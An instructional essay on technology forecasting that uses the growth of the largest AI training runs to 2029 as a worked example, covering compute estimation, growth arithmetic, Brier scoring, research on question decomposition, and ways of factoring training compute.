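# Breaking down a technology forecast: factors, outside and inside views, and sources of error

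## What the forecaster has to produce

Technology forecasting means estimating how capable, large, cheap or widespread a technology will be by some future date. Statistical models work well when there is plenty of closely related data. A new technology usually lacks such data, so the forecaster has to estimate a number from a few loosely similar past cases and some general knowledge. *Course Overview*, the opening chapter of a university-style course on forecasting, compares statistical modeling with thirty or more data points to calculation, and forecasting with ten or fewer to estimation.

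Much of the skill in forecasting is breaking the estimate into parts. A forecaster can write the unknown quantity as a product of factors, estimate each one, and multiply them. It also helps to estimate the same quantity twice, once from the record of similar cases and once from the causes at work in this one, and compare the results. The training of large AI models is a good example to follow because the growth is fast and the forecast date is close enough for someone to check the answer.

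### The running question

The forecaster has to estimate how many times larger the largest AI training run completed by 31 December 2029 will be than the largest one known in December 2026. The answer is a plain multiple, such as 20 or 200.

A developer trains a model by having computers repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the training data well. "Larger" refers to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s, or operations per second, which measures a chip's speed.

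When a developer publishes no total, outsiders can often work one out. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, explains two ways of doing it in *Estimation*. One starts from the hardware. OpenAI trained its image model ImageGPT for roughly 2,500 chip-days on a chip with a top speed of 125 trillion operations per second. Real training runs fall well short of top speed, so Epoch AI assumes 30% of it, and a day has 86,400 seconds:

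2,500 × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 × 86,400 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The other way to estimate training compute starts from the model's design. Making one prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more, so training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data. For language models, the examples are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A made-up model with 100 billion parameters, trained on one pass through 10 trillion tokens, would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

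Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* settles the running question. This public database covered over 3,700 models in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Its compute charts show only models for which Epoch AI has an estimate, and those estimates depend on what companies disclose, so a secret run would not count. Epoch AI counts an operation on short, coarse numbers the same as one on long, precise numbers. If a developer builds on a pretrained model, Epoch AI includes the compute behind that model in the total, but records later finetuning in a separate column.

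Today's largest run will still be a completed run in 2029, so the record in such a database cannot fall, and the answer must be at least 1. The newest model may not be the largest. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI argues that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. A run that finishes in November 2029 also may not appear in the database until well into 2030. Poleg, in *Frontier training compute*, charts the record by month of publication and warns that recent months can change as Epoch AI adds models.

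The baseline is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI called it the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), the Italian version of a *New York Times* article, puts Astra's training compute at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP and gives figures for four earlier OpenAI models. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

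| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Base-10 logarithm | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 19.3 | |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 5 × 10²¹ | 21.7 | about 280 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 24.4 | about 520 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 25.3 | about 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10²⁷ | just under 27 | about 45 |

Epoch AI named Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in a summary probably written before Astra came out. The baseline here is 10²⁷ FLOP, though published estimates for undisclosed runs can be several times too high or too low.

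The question asks for a multiple because of that doubt. A forecast that the record will grow fivefold a year gives the same answer even if Astra really took half as much compute. But a forecaster who starts from the number of chips likely to exist in 2029 gets a total in FLOP and has to divide it by the baseline, so any error in the baseline carries into the result.

### Who needs the number

Companies need forecasts to set their budgets. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending covers both training and running models. Training costs alone have been growing about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

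Builders of data centers and power supplies need the number earlier than anyone. By Epoch AI's figures, a data center that draws a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million US homes, takes about two years to build. For a training run of a few months to finish at a new site of that size in December 2029, construction has to start around the middle of 2027. Bhatia reports that the energy needed to train the largest models is doubling every year.

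Lawmakers have written training compute thresholds into rules. The European Union's AI Act places requirements on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI Diffusion Framework in the United States set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025). More models exceed a fixed threshold as training runs grow, and Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European one by the end of 2028. Astra, at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, is already at about a hundred times the European threshold.

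*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) supports such thresholds because larger runs have produced more capable models, which can do more damage. It also advises regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures. Training compute has since become a weaker guide to capability. When European lawmakers drafted the Act, pretraining, the first stage of training, took 90–99% of all training compute and tracked capability reasonably well, but Epoch AI finds that developers now get much of their improvement from other methods. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic has clarified that this includes the later stages of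 training. A forecast of the largest run is therefore useful for planning chips, power and money, but much less useful for predicting what the best model will be able to do.

### Growth multiples, doubling times and log scales

People describe the growth of compute in three ways, and it is useful to be able to switch between them. The yearly growth multiple, *g*, is the factor by which compute grows each year. After *t* years at a steady rate, compute has grown by a factor of *g* to the power *t*. The doubling time is how long compute takes to double. The third way uses orders of magnitude, each of which is a factor of ten.

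Orders of magnitude are the units of a log scale. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power of ten that gives that number, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. On a log scale equal distances stand for equal multiples: the step from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ is as long as the step from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, although the second adds ten times as many operations. Steady growth, which curves ever more steeply on an ordinary chart, makes a straight line on a log scale. The conversions are:

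orders of magnitude per year = log₁₀ *g*

doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀ 2 ÷ log₁₀ *g*

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. That is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.70), or a doubling every 5.2 months (12 × 0.301 ÷ 0.699). The same Epoch AI page gives growth rates for three related quantities, and the table's last column shows the total growth if each rate held for three years.

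| Quantity | Yearly multiple | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | Multiple after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, leading language models | 5 | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 125 |
| Cost of training | 3.5 | 0.54 | 6.6 months | 43 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5 | 0.40 | 9 months | 16 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49 | 0.17 | 1.7 years | 3.3 |

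Small differences in the yearly multiple become large ones after three years. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 around its figure of 5. Four cubed is 64 and six cubed is 216, so the two ends of the interval differ by more than a factor of three after three years. The interval covers only the uncertainty in measuring past growth, and future growth could be different.

The result also depends on the starting date. December 2026 to the end of 2029 is about three years, and a fivefold change each year compounds to a factor of 125. Starting from Astra's launch in September 2026 makes it 3.3 years and raises the factor to about 210. Either date is defensible, but a forecaster has to choose one and keep to it, and three years is simpler.

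The same arithmetic can turn past growth into a yearly rate. OpenAI's training compute grew about 45-fold between GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and Astra, three and a half years later. The yearly multiple is 45 to the power 1/3.5, or about 3, well below the 5 in Epoch AI's trend. Two models from one company are weak evidence, and Epoch AI's trend follows the five largest models at each point across all companies, but the gap suggests how much a forecast can depend on which period of the past the forecaster picks.

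### Median, 80% range and Brier score

A usable forecast has at least three numbers, a median and the two ends of an 80% range, because a single number doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. The forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to fall above or below the median. The 80% range runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, so the forecaster sees a one in ten chance that the result will fall below the range and a one in ten chance that it will fall above. If a forecaster's ranges are well calibrated, about eight in ten of them will contain the result.

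A made-up forecast for the running question might have a median of 50 and an 80% range of 10 to 250. On an ordinary scale it looks lopsided, since the top of the range is 200 above the median and the bottom is only 40 below. On a log scale it is symmetrical, because each end is a factor of five from the median. This is the usual shape for quantities that grow by multiplication.

The same three numbers give three probabilities: 90% that the multiple will exceed 10, 50% that it will exceed 50, and 10% that it will exceed 250. That makes the forecast easy to score. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement came true and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If the multiple turns out to be 60, the first two statements are true and the third is false, so the squared differences are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.01, and the score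 is 0.09. If it is 300, the third statement is also true, so its squared difference is 0.81 and the score is about 0.36. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

The squaring has a purpose. Suppose a forecaster believes that a statement has probability *q* but reports *p*. The score that the forecaster should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

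The last term does not depend on the reported probability, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. The score on a single question is still weak evidence of skill, because luck can make a good forecaster score worse than a bad one.

### The two views and the order of work

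An outside view is a forecast based on how comparable past cases turned out. For the running question, a forecaster might look at how much the record for training compute grew over earlier three-year periods.

An inside view is a forecast based on a model of the causes and limits in the particular case. Here the forecaster would estimate how many chips one developer could buy, power and run together by 2029, and how long it could run them.

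*Course Overview* divides forecasting into three broad steps: form a picture of how the thing works, list the considerations that bear on the answer, and combine them into a probability distribution. Its example is a forecast, made on 17 January 2022, of the Covid cases that authorities would report a week later. The considerations included the current count, its rate of growth, and whether the laboratories could keep up with testing. A forecast that breaks a quantity into factors needs a finer division:

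1. Decide whether to split the question at all. Splitting takes effort and can bring in errors of its own.
2. Choose the factors. For training compute, the usual ones are the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run.
3. Take an outside view and an inside view, either of the whole quantity or of each factor.
4. Multiply the factors, with their ranges as well as their medians.
5. Combine the two views into a single median and 80% range.
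6. List what could make the forecast wrong. Once forecasters have had some practice in judging probabilities, *Course Overview* warns, their big misses come mostly from an important consideration that they never thought of. In the Covid example, a backlog of unreported cases could have thrown off a forecast with perfectly good arithmetic.
7. Rank the uncertainties by how much each one widens the range, and put further research into those at the top.
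8. Score the forecast once the result is in, and trace the error back to the step that caused it.

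## When splitting a question helps

A forecaster first decides whether to split the question. Researchers call splitting it "decomposition". When the parts are rough guesses, people often call the result a Fermi estimate, after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

Splitting a question appeals to forecasters because people usually know more than they can express in one number. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) give the example of a new magazine about raising exotic animals. Most people would say they have no idea what its circulation will be, yet they would feel sure it is between 1,000 and 100 million. Splitting the question lets them use what they know, and errors in the parts may partly cancel out. In experiments, though, splitting has made some estimates much better and a few much worse.

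### Large numbers that people know little about

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) gave 151 students at the Wharton School questions with known answers. About half answered the questions directly, and the rest answered versions that the researchers had split into parts. One question asked how many postcards Philadelphia high-school students had sent in to win a rock concert for their school. The split version asked for the area's population, the percentage in high school, the percentage of those students who took part, and the number of cards each participant sent.

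The researchers scored each answer by its error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the truth divided by the smaller. A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer five times too high or too low scores 5. Splitting the question did significantly better in nine of 13 comparisons across three groups of students, and slightly worse in only one, with an error ratio of 6.0 against 5.9.

Splitting helped most where the students knew least. Nearly everyone had a fair idea of the number of families in the United States, and splitting hardly changed their answers. When they estimated how many pounds of tobacco the country produced, 64% of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the split ones. The question about postcards was the hardest. In one group, splitting cut its median error ratio from 831 to 148, a large improvement that still left the estimates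 very inaccurate.

MacGregor and Armstrong then looked for the limits of the method. They recruited 280 people through a student newspaper in Oregon and randomly assigned them direct or split versions of ten problems. Six had answers in the millions or billions, and the other four had answers of about 4,000 or less. The table gives the error ratio for each problem, averaged on a log scale. The last column divides the direct error by the split error, so a figure below 1 means splitting increased the error.

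| Quantity (United States unless noted) | True value | Error, direct | Error, split | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 | 20 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 | 0.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 | 1.3 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 | 50 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
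| Bushels of wheat per year, worldwide | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Presidents so far | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 | 0.1 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 | 0.5 |

MacGregor and Armstrong describe the result for the six large quantities as roughly a 20-fold improvement. They subtracted the split error from the direct error for each problem and took the median difference, 19.8. Dividing the direct error by the split error, as in the table, gives a median improvement of about fourfold. The gains were statistically clear only for area, car accidents and wheat. Splitting did worse on three of the four small quantities, though only the result for Argentine immigrants was statistically clear.

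Their explanation is that people have little feel for very large numbers and guess more moderate ones instead. About three quarters of the direct guesses for car accidents were below 1.5 million, but the true figure was 24.1 million. Researchers also have trouble with large numbers. A misprint in the 1975 paper turned 66.5 million postcards into 66.5 billion, and other papers repeated the figure without anyone questioning it.

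Language models make the same kind of error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 fairly small models on 529 estimation problems. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the changeover at about two million, even though the prompts asked for explicit reasoning. Averaging thirty answers from the same model typically cut the error by less than 2%, because a model tends to repeat its error.

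### Three conditions, and how Argentine immigrants broke them

MacGregor and Armstrong set out three conditions for a good split. The whole should be hard to estimate directly. Each part should be easier to estimate, with a smaller proportional error. The errors in the parts should not all tend in the same direction, because two factors that are each 20% too high make the product 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44).

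The wheat problem met all three conditions, and its error fell from 46 to 7. The question about Argentine immigrants did not meet all three. People who answered it directly were typically wrong by a factor of five. The split version required them to estimate the population of the United States, and the median error on that figure was a factor of two. The parts were no easier to estimate than the whole, since the middle half of the guesses spanned about a factor of ten both for each part and for the direct answers. After the parts were multiplied, the middle half of the results spanned a factor of about 140, from roughly 4,000 to 550,000. The true figure was 2,800, so at least three quarters of the split answers were too high.

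A real forecaster would look up the population, which would have removed a factor of about two from an average error of 47. The larger problem was that the question concerned a few thousand immigrants, but the split made people start from a very large number and reduce it using guesses no better than the original guess.

The 1994 paper also reanalyzes an earlier experiment by MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic, with much the same result. Splitting the question cut the typical error ratio from 99 to 3 for six large quantities on which people disagreed widely, but raised it from 1.8 to 2.3 for five smaller quantities on which they roughly agreed.

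The researchers wrote the splits in these experiments, but forecasters usually have to write their own. In a small side test in 1975, eleven students who made their own splits did worse on both questions than eleven who received ready-made ones, although the differences could have been chance. Splitting also did little to reduce overconfidence. In 1994, people who split the question expected 33% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 9% were. For direct answers, the figures were 39% and 11%.

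### Trends with opposing causes

Most of these questions had answers in an almanac. Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum (2005), in *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, tested splitting on time series, where the task is to predict later values from earlier ones. They focused on series that different causes push in opposite directions. For example, more traffic increases road deaths, while safer cars reduce them. A single trend line combines both effects, but a forecaster can project miles driven and deaths per mile separately, then multiply the results.

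They expected this to work under two conditions. The forecaster must know enough about the subject to find parts in which the causes all push in the same direction, and must be able to forecast each part fairly accurately. The forecaster can test the second condition by holding back some of the past data and checking how well a forecast of each part would have matched it.

They made 800 forecasts, from one to ten years ahead, for 12 annual series that included car accidents, computer sales and cigarette production. In the nine series that fully or partly met the conditions, splitting cut the typical percentage error by more than half. In the other three, it made little difference. This is the closest evidence to the running question, which also concerns a quantity that changes from year to year. It favors splitting when the parts are predictable.

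### Splitting in groups

*Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies run in online chatrooms in Argentina. In the first, 125 groups of four discussed estimation questions however they liked. Groups that split the problem more tended to make smaller errors, but the correlation was weak (−0.20) and can't show that splitting was the cause.

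The second study was an experiment with 60 groups. Half were told to break the problem into smaller estimates, and half were told to share their first guesses and combine them. The groups that broke the problem down did better by 0.26 standard deviations, a small effect. The 95% interval (−0.09 to 0.61) included zero, although a separate test comparing ranks found a barely significant difference (*p* = 0.039).

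In the third study, all 160 people had to split the question, 80 in groups and 80 alone. Those in groups ended up with smaller errors, again by 0.26 standard deviations (interval 0.07 to 0.44). Because everyone split the question, this comparison tests the effect of working in a group rather than the effect of splitting. People in groups more often wrote remarks like "too much" or "better", and those remarks were associated with smaller errors later. A split estimate gives other people something specific to correct, such as the number of steps on each floor of a tower.

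The choice of questions puts this result slightly at odds with the 1994 findings. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues asked for things like the number of *Friends* episodes (236) and the length of a Buenos Aires subway line (10,800 meters). No answer was above 10,800 in the units requested, so these were the small quantities on which splitting had mostly failed before. However, the 1994 experiment compared splitting with one person's direct guess, while this one compared it with a group's pooled guesses.

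Some experiments that use Fermi's name test a method other than splitting a question into factors. Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, asked people to revise estimates about an animal, such as its lifespan, by thinking of two similar animals. That is closer to an outside view than to multiplying factors. Averaging the first and second estimates improved a slightly larger share of answers than in the control group, but the difference was well within chance.

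### Does it work for probabilities?

*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum post by the pseudonymous writer niplav, argues that most of this evidence is about the wrong task. Forecasters often list the things that must all happen for an event to occur, give each a probability, and multiply the probabilities. Success at estimating tobacco production is weak evidence about whether this method works.

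Multiplying the probabilities of the steps may also give too low an estimate, as several writers cited by Niplav argue. Suppose a forecaster lists six steps and gives each a probability of 80%. The product is 26%. But if the first three steps succeed, the last three may be much more likely than they looked at the start, and the event might also come about by a route not on the list.

The post quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found surprisingly few studies that compared split forecasts with a control group. The successes they found concerned time series. They also cite Goodwin and Wright's warning that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if making so many judgments tires people. Niplav suggested a quick test in which four forecasters would spend 20 minutes on each question, sometimes splitting it and sometimes not, and together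 make 70 forecasts in under six hours.

Two experiments with language models have since tried something similar on real future events. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) took 500 yes-or-no questions about the last months of 2025, on subjects such as regulation, court cases and diplomacy. An AI agent wrote three to five sub-questions for each one. (*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, also from 2026, studies how well models can pick the sub-questions that matter.) OpenAI's GPT-5 researched and forecast the sub-questions, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro was then given all of that material and made the final forecast.

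The Brier score improved from 0.141 for the direct forecasts to 0.132 for the split ones. Bosse and colleagues repeatedly resampled the questions to see how much luck might matter, and the split forecasts scored better in 94.4% of the samples. This is decent evidence of a small gain, but weaker evidence that splitting caused it, because the split forecasts also used more research, most of it done two days later. A fair comparison would give the direct forecasts the same extra research.

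The gain in Brier score came from better calibration. With the extra material, the model's stated probabilities more closely matched how often things happened, and calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008. The Brier score also partly reflects how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, and the measure of this separation got slightly worse, falling from 0.091 to 0.083.

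Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) got a less encouraging result in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They tested 37 additions to a plain forecasting prompt on four 2024 models, using 100 questions about events in December 2024. The table shows the change in Brier score for the most relevant prompts. A minus sign means the prompt helped, and an asterisk marks a result that stayed significant after a correction for the number of prompts. The main analysis accounted for differences between questions and between models, while the simpler analysis did not.

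| Prompt | Main analysis | Simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Say how often the event would occur in similar cases | −0.014 | −0.019* |
| Start from the historical base rate, then adjust | −0.011 | −0.016* |
| Split by time period | −0.008 | −0.013 |
| Split the event into parts | +0.007 | +0.002 |
| Make a Fermi estimate | +0.008 | +0.004 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030* | +0.025* |
| Propose answers, evaluate them, select one | +0.033* | +0.028* |

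None of the three splitting prompts made a significant difference to accuracy. Prompts about base rates, the rates at which similar events have happened before, helped slightly, but the benefit appeared only in the simpler analysis. Asking for Bayesian reasoning, which means starting from a probability and revising it as evidence comes in, made the forecasts less accurate. It also made them more extreme, at an average of 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain prompt. With the Fermi prompt, the average was 17 points, with no gain in accuracy.

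A second round used longer prompts and added two reasoning models. No prompt reliably helped, and one, written by expert human forecasters, made the scores significantly worse, by 0.023. That prompt is a kind of split, because it has the model think of two or three related statements and give new odds for the event if each were true.

These models were weak forecasters by current standards. Their average Brier scores in the first round were between 0.21 and 0.23, close to the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. They also had to rely on their training data, which ended months before the events in question. Splitting a question gives a model in that position little new information. In the experiment by Bosse and colleagues, each sub-question triggered a new search. That difference could explain why one study found a gain and the other did not, though the models and the questions also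 differed.

Niplav's objection therefore still applies to chains of multiplied probabilities. Schoenegger and colleagues found no benefit from splitting events, and the forecasts that did improve used sub-questions as background for a fresh judgment instead of multiplying probabilities. The objection is weaker for forecasts of quantities, where the time-series results are good.

### A rule for when to split

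MacGregor and Armstrong turned their results into a procedure. The forecaster first rates how uncertain the target is. If it is very uncertain, about 20 people estimate it directly, and splitting becomes an option if the highest quarter of those estimates average seven digits or more. The forecaster then compares how much people disagree about the whole, each part, and the recombined answer, and keeps the direct estimates if they agree best.

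The seven-digit test depends on the units, an obvious weakness that they acknowledge. The size of the largest training run of 2029 will have about thirty digits in FLOP and perhaps two or three as a multiple of today's record, but changing the units adds no knowledge about 2029.

Agreement can mislead too. On car accidents, people who answered directly agreed with each other more than people who split, so the procedure would have kept the direct estimates, which were wrong by a factor of 93. They agreed on a number that was much too low. (The published spread of the split estimates implies an average error of at least 2.7, and not the 1.9 in the table, but the gain is enormous either way.)

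A simpler rule fits the experiments better: split when the parts let the forecaster use information that a direct estimate would leave out. In practice:

1. Write down a direct estimate and an 80% range before splitting. If the range is already narrow enough for the decision at hand, stop there.
2. Choose parts with better evidence behind them than the whole has, such as a figure to look up or a steady past trend. Where there are enough past data, test how well each part could have been forecast.
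3. Be suspicious of a split in which one mistake would push several parts the same way.
4. Show the parts to someone else.
5. For the probability of an event, use the sub-questions to guide research, and don't trust the product of a long chain.

The running question passes the first test. Past data support growth of about threefold to sixfold a year, or 27-fold to 216-fold over three years, which is too wide a range for anyone planning a power station. Some of the parts have good evidence, since chip makers publish the speed of their chips and Epoch AI tracks how much computing power those makers sell. Outsiders know much less about how many of those chips one developer will devote to a single run. If the forecaster can only guess at that number, the split could fail in the same way as the one for Argentine immigrants, so the direct estimate is worth keeping for comparison with the product.

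## Choosing the factors

A forecaster can split training compute into factors in several ways. Any set of factors works in principle if the product is in FLOP, but the sets need different data, and each makes certain mistakes easy. The table gives four versions. In the units column, "s" stands for seconds.

| Starting point | Training compute equals | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilization × time | chips × (FLOP/s ÷ chips) × s |
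| Money | spending on chips × FLOP/s per dollar × utilization × time | $ × (FLOP/s ÷ $) × s |
| Silicon | chip area produced × FLOP/s per mm² × share used × utilization × time | mm² × (FLOP/s ÷ mm²) × s |
| World supply | world computing stock × share used × utilization × time | FLOP/s × s |

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's top speed that it reaches in training, which Epoch AI puts at about 30–50% for large runs. Utilization and "share used" are fractions, so they have no units. The units of the other factors cancel to leave FLOP. If they don't, the forecaster has left out a factor or counted one twice.

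### Starting from hardware or money

The hardware formula is the one behind the ImageGPT estimate. It needs the number and type of chips and the length of the run, which developers sometimes publish. Suppose a made-up run uses 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for 100 days at 40% utilization. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, gives this generation of chips a speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the run takes

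100,000 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (100 × 86,400) ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is close to the published estimate for Astra.

This formula's weakness is that "a chip" keeps changing. The B200 contains two large pieces of silicon, or dies, of about 800 square millimeters each. Dean expected Nvidia's later Rubin chip to be six times as fast as the H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, but attributed a factor of 2.4 of that to size alone. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while their combined computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI. Someone who forecasts the number of chips and the speed per chip separately has to assume the same kind of chip in both forecasts.

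Speed also depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. Most chips can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Since both kinds of operation count equally in Epoch AI's database, a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can record more training compute on the same hardware.

The money formula uses a budget and the amount of computing power a dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, where each operation is multiplied by the number of bits involved. For 16-bit numbers, that is about 8.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. A hypothetical $3 billion of chips, run for 100 days at 40% utilization, would then give about 9.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the same as before.

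A factor measured in dollars, such as FLOP/s per dollar, reflects chip makers' profits as well as technology. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* compares the production cost with reported selling prices of $30,000 to $40,000, which implies a margin of about 80% on the chip itself. Nvidia's overall margin is lower, around 73%. If competition forced Nvidia to halve its prices, FLOP/s per dollar would double without any better chips or new factories.

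The average can also move when buyers change supplier. Google and Amazon design their own chips, so Epoch AI prices those at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. At those prices, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at the end of 2025, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. Some of that difference is Nvidia's margin, and an outside buyer would probably have paid more for the TPU. The average has also risen unevenly. It grew 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips, so growth in any single year can be far from the overall rate of 49% a year.

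"Spending" in this formula has to mean the purchase price of the chips, not rent, because rent already grows with the length of the run. The made-up run above takes 240 million chip-hours (100,000 × 100 × 24), which would cost $720 million to rent at a made-up $3 an hour. Using that figure in place of the $3 billion purchase price would make the answer about a quarter of what it should be. To work from rent, the forecaster should divide it by the hourly price to get chip-hours, then multiply by the operations one chip performs in an hour.

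### Starting from silicon or world supply

The silicon formula starts with chip production. Dean used its first two factors, the area of AI chips produced and their performance per unit of area, to forecast the world's supply of AI computing power. Dean projected that area would grow 1.65-fold a year and performance per unit of area 1.35-fold, for combined growth of about 2.2-fold a year. These figures are for each year's production, so a forecaster also has to add the chips from earlier years that are still running.

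Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* gives quarterly estimates of the inputs: the silicon wafers from which manufacturers cut dies, the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the dies, and the advanced packaging that joins the two. The formula uses silicon, which has not been the scarce input. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's supply of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, by value, but only about 12% of the advanced logic dies. A forecast based only on the silicon supply would therefore predict far too many chips. Defects also waste some of the silicon, and Epoch AI assumes that only 40–70% of B200 dies work.

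The world-supply formula replaces area and performance per area with a single figure for the world's total AI computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates this from company reports, analysts and the press. It converts each chip to H100-equivalents, so a chip that does 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3. Most of its 90% intervals span about a factor of two.

Fewer chips are running than have been sold, because installation takes time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were in operation if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI had around 1.7 million, or 10–15% of those in operation.

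The difficult factor is "share used", because it combines the company's share of the world's chips with the portion of its own chips that it puts into a single run. Outsiders can rarely see the second share. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the figures were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest paid for things like experiments and synthetic data. These figures exclude the compute needed to serve customers.

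Those are shares of spending over a period. A run that occupies 40% of a company's chips for three months uses only 10% of the year's supply, so the forecast should multiply each share by the period it covers, either the full year or the length of the run.

The share of computing power that goes to one training run can also fall while everything else grows. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used a smaller training run than GPT-4.5, even though it came out in 2025, when OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled.

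Dean's forecast from April 2025 shows how much depends on this factor. For a run ending in February 2026, Dean assumed a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents, a 9% share for the leading company, and 40% of that company's chips in training. Running the resulting 650,000 or so H100-equivalents for eight months at 30% utilization gives 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Astra came out seven months after that date and was trained with about a quarter as much compute. The first two assumptions imply 1.6 million H100-equivalents for the leading company, close to the 1.7 million that Epoch AI later estimated for OpenAI. Most of the error must therefore be in the share of chips used for one run, the length of the run, or utilization.

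### Epoch AI's decomposition of past growth

Epoch AI used the hardware formula to work out why training compute has grown. It took 63 models released since 2018, each among the ten largest at its release, and excluded models finetuned from existing ones. For each factor, it fitted a straight line to the factor's logarithm over time, then repeated the fit on 500 random resamplings of the models to see how much the slope varied. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the yearly multiples.

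| Factor | Yearly multiple | 10th to 90th percentile | Base-10 logarithm | Share of growth | Multiple after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 0.228 | 41% | 4.8 |
| Speed per chip | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 0.149 | 27% | 2.8 |
| Training time | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 0.185 | 33% | 3.6 |
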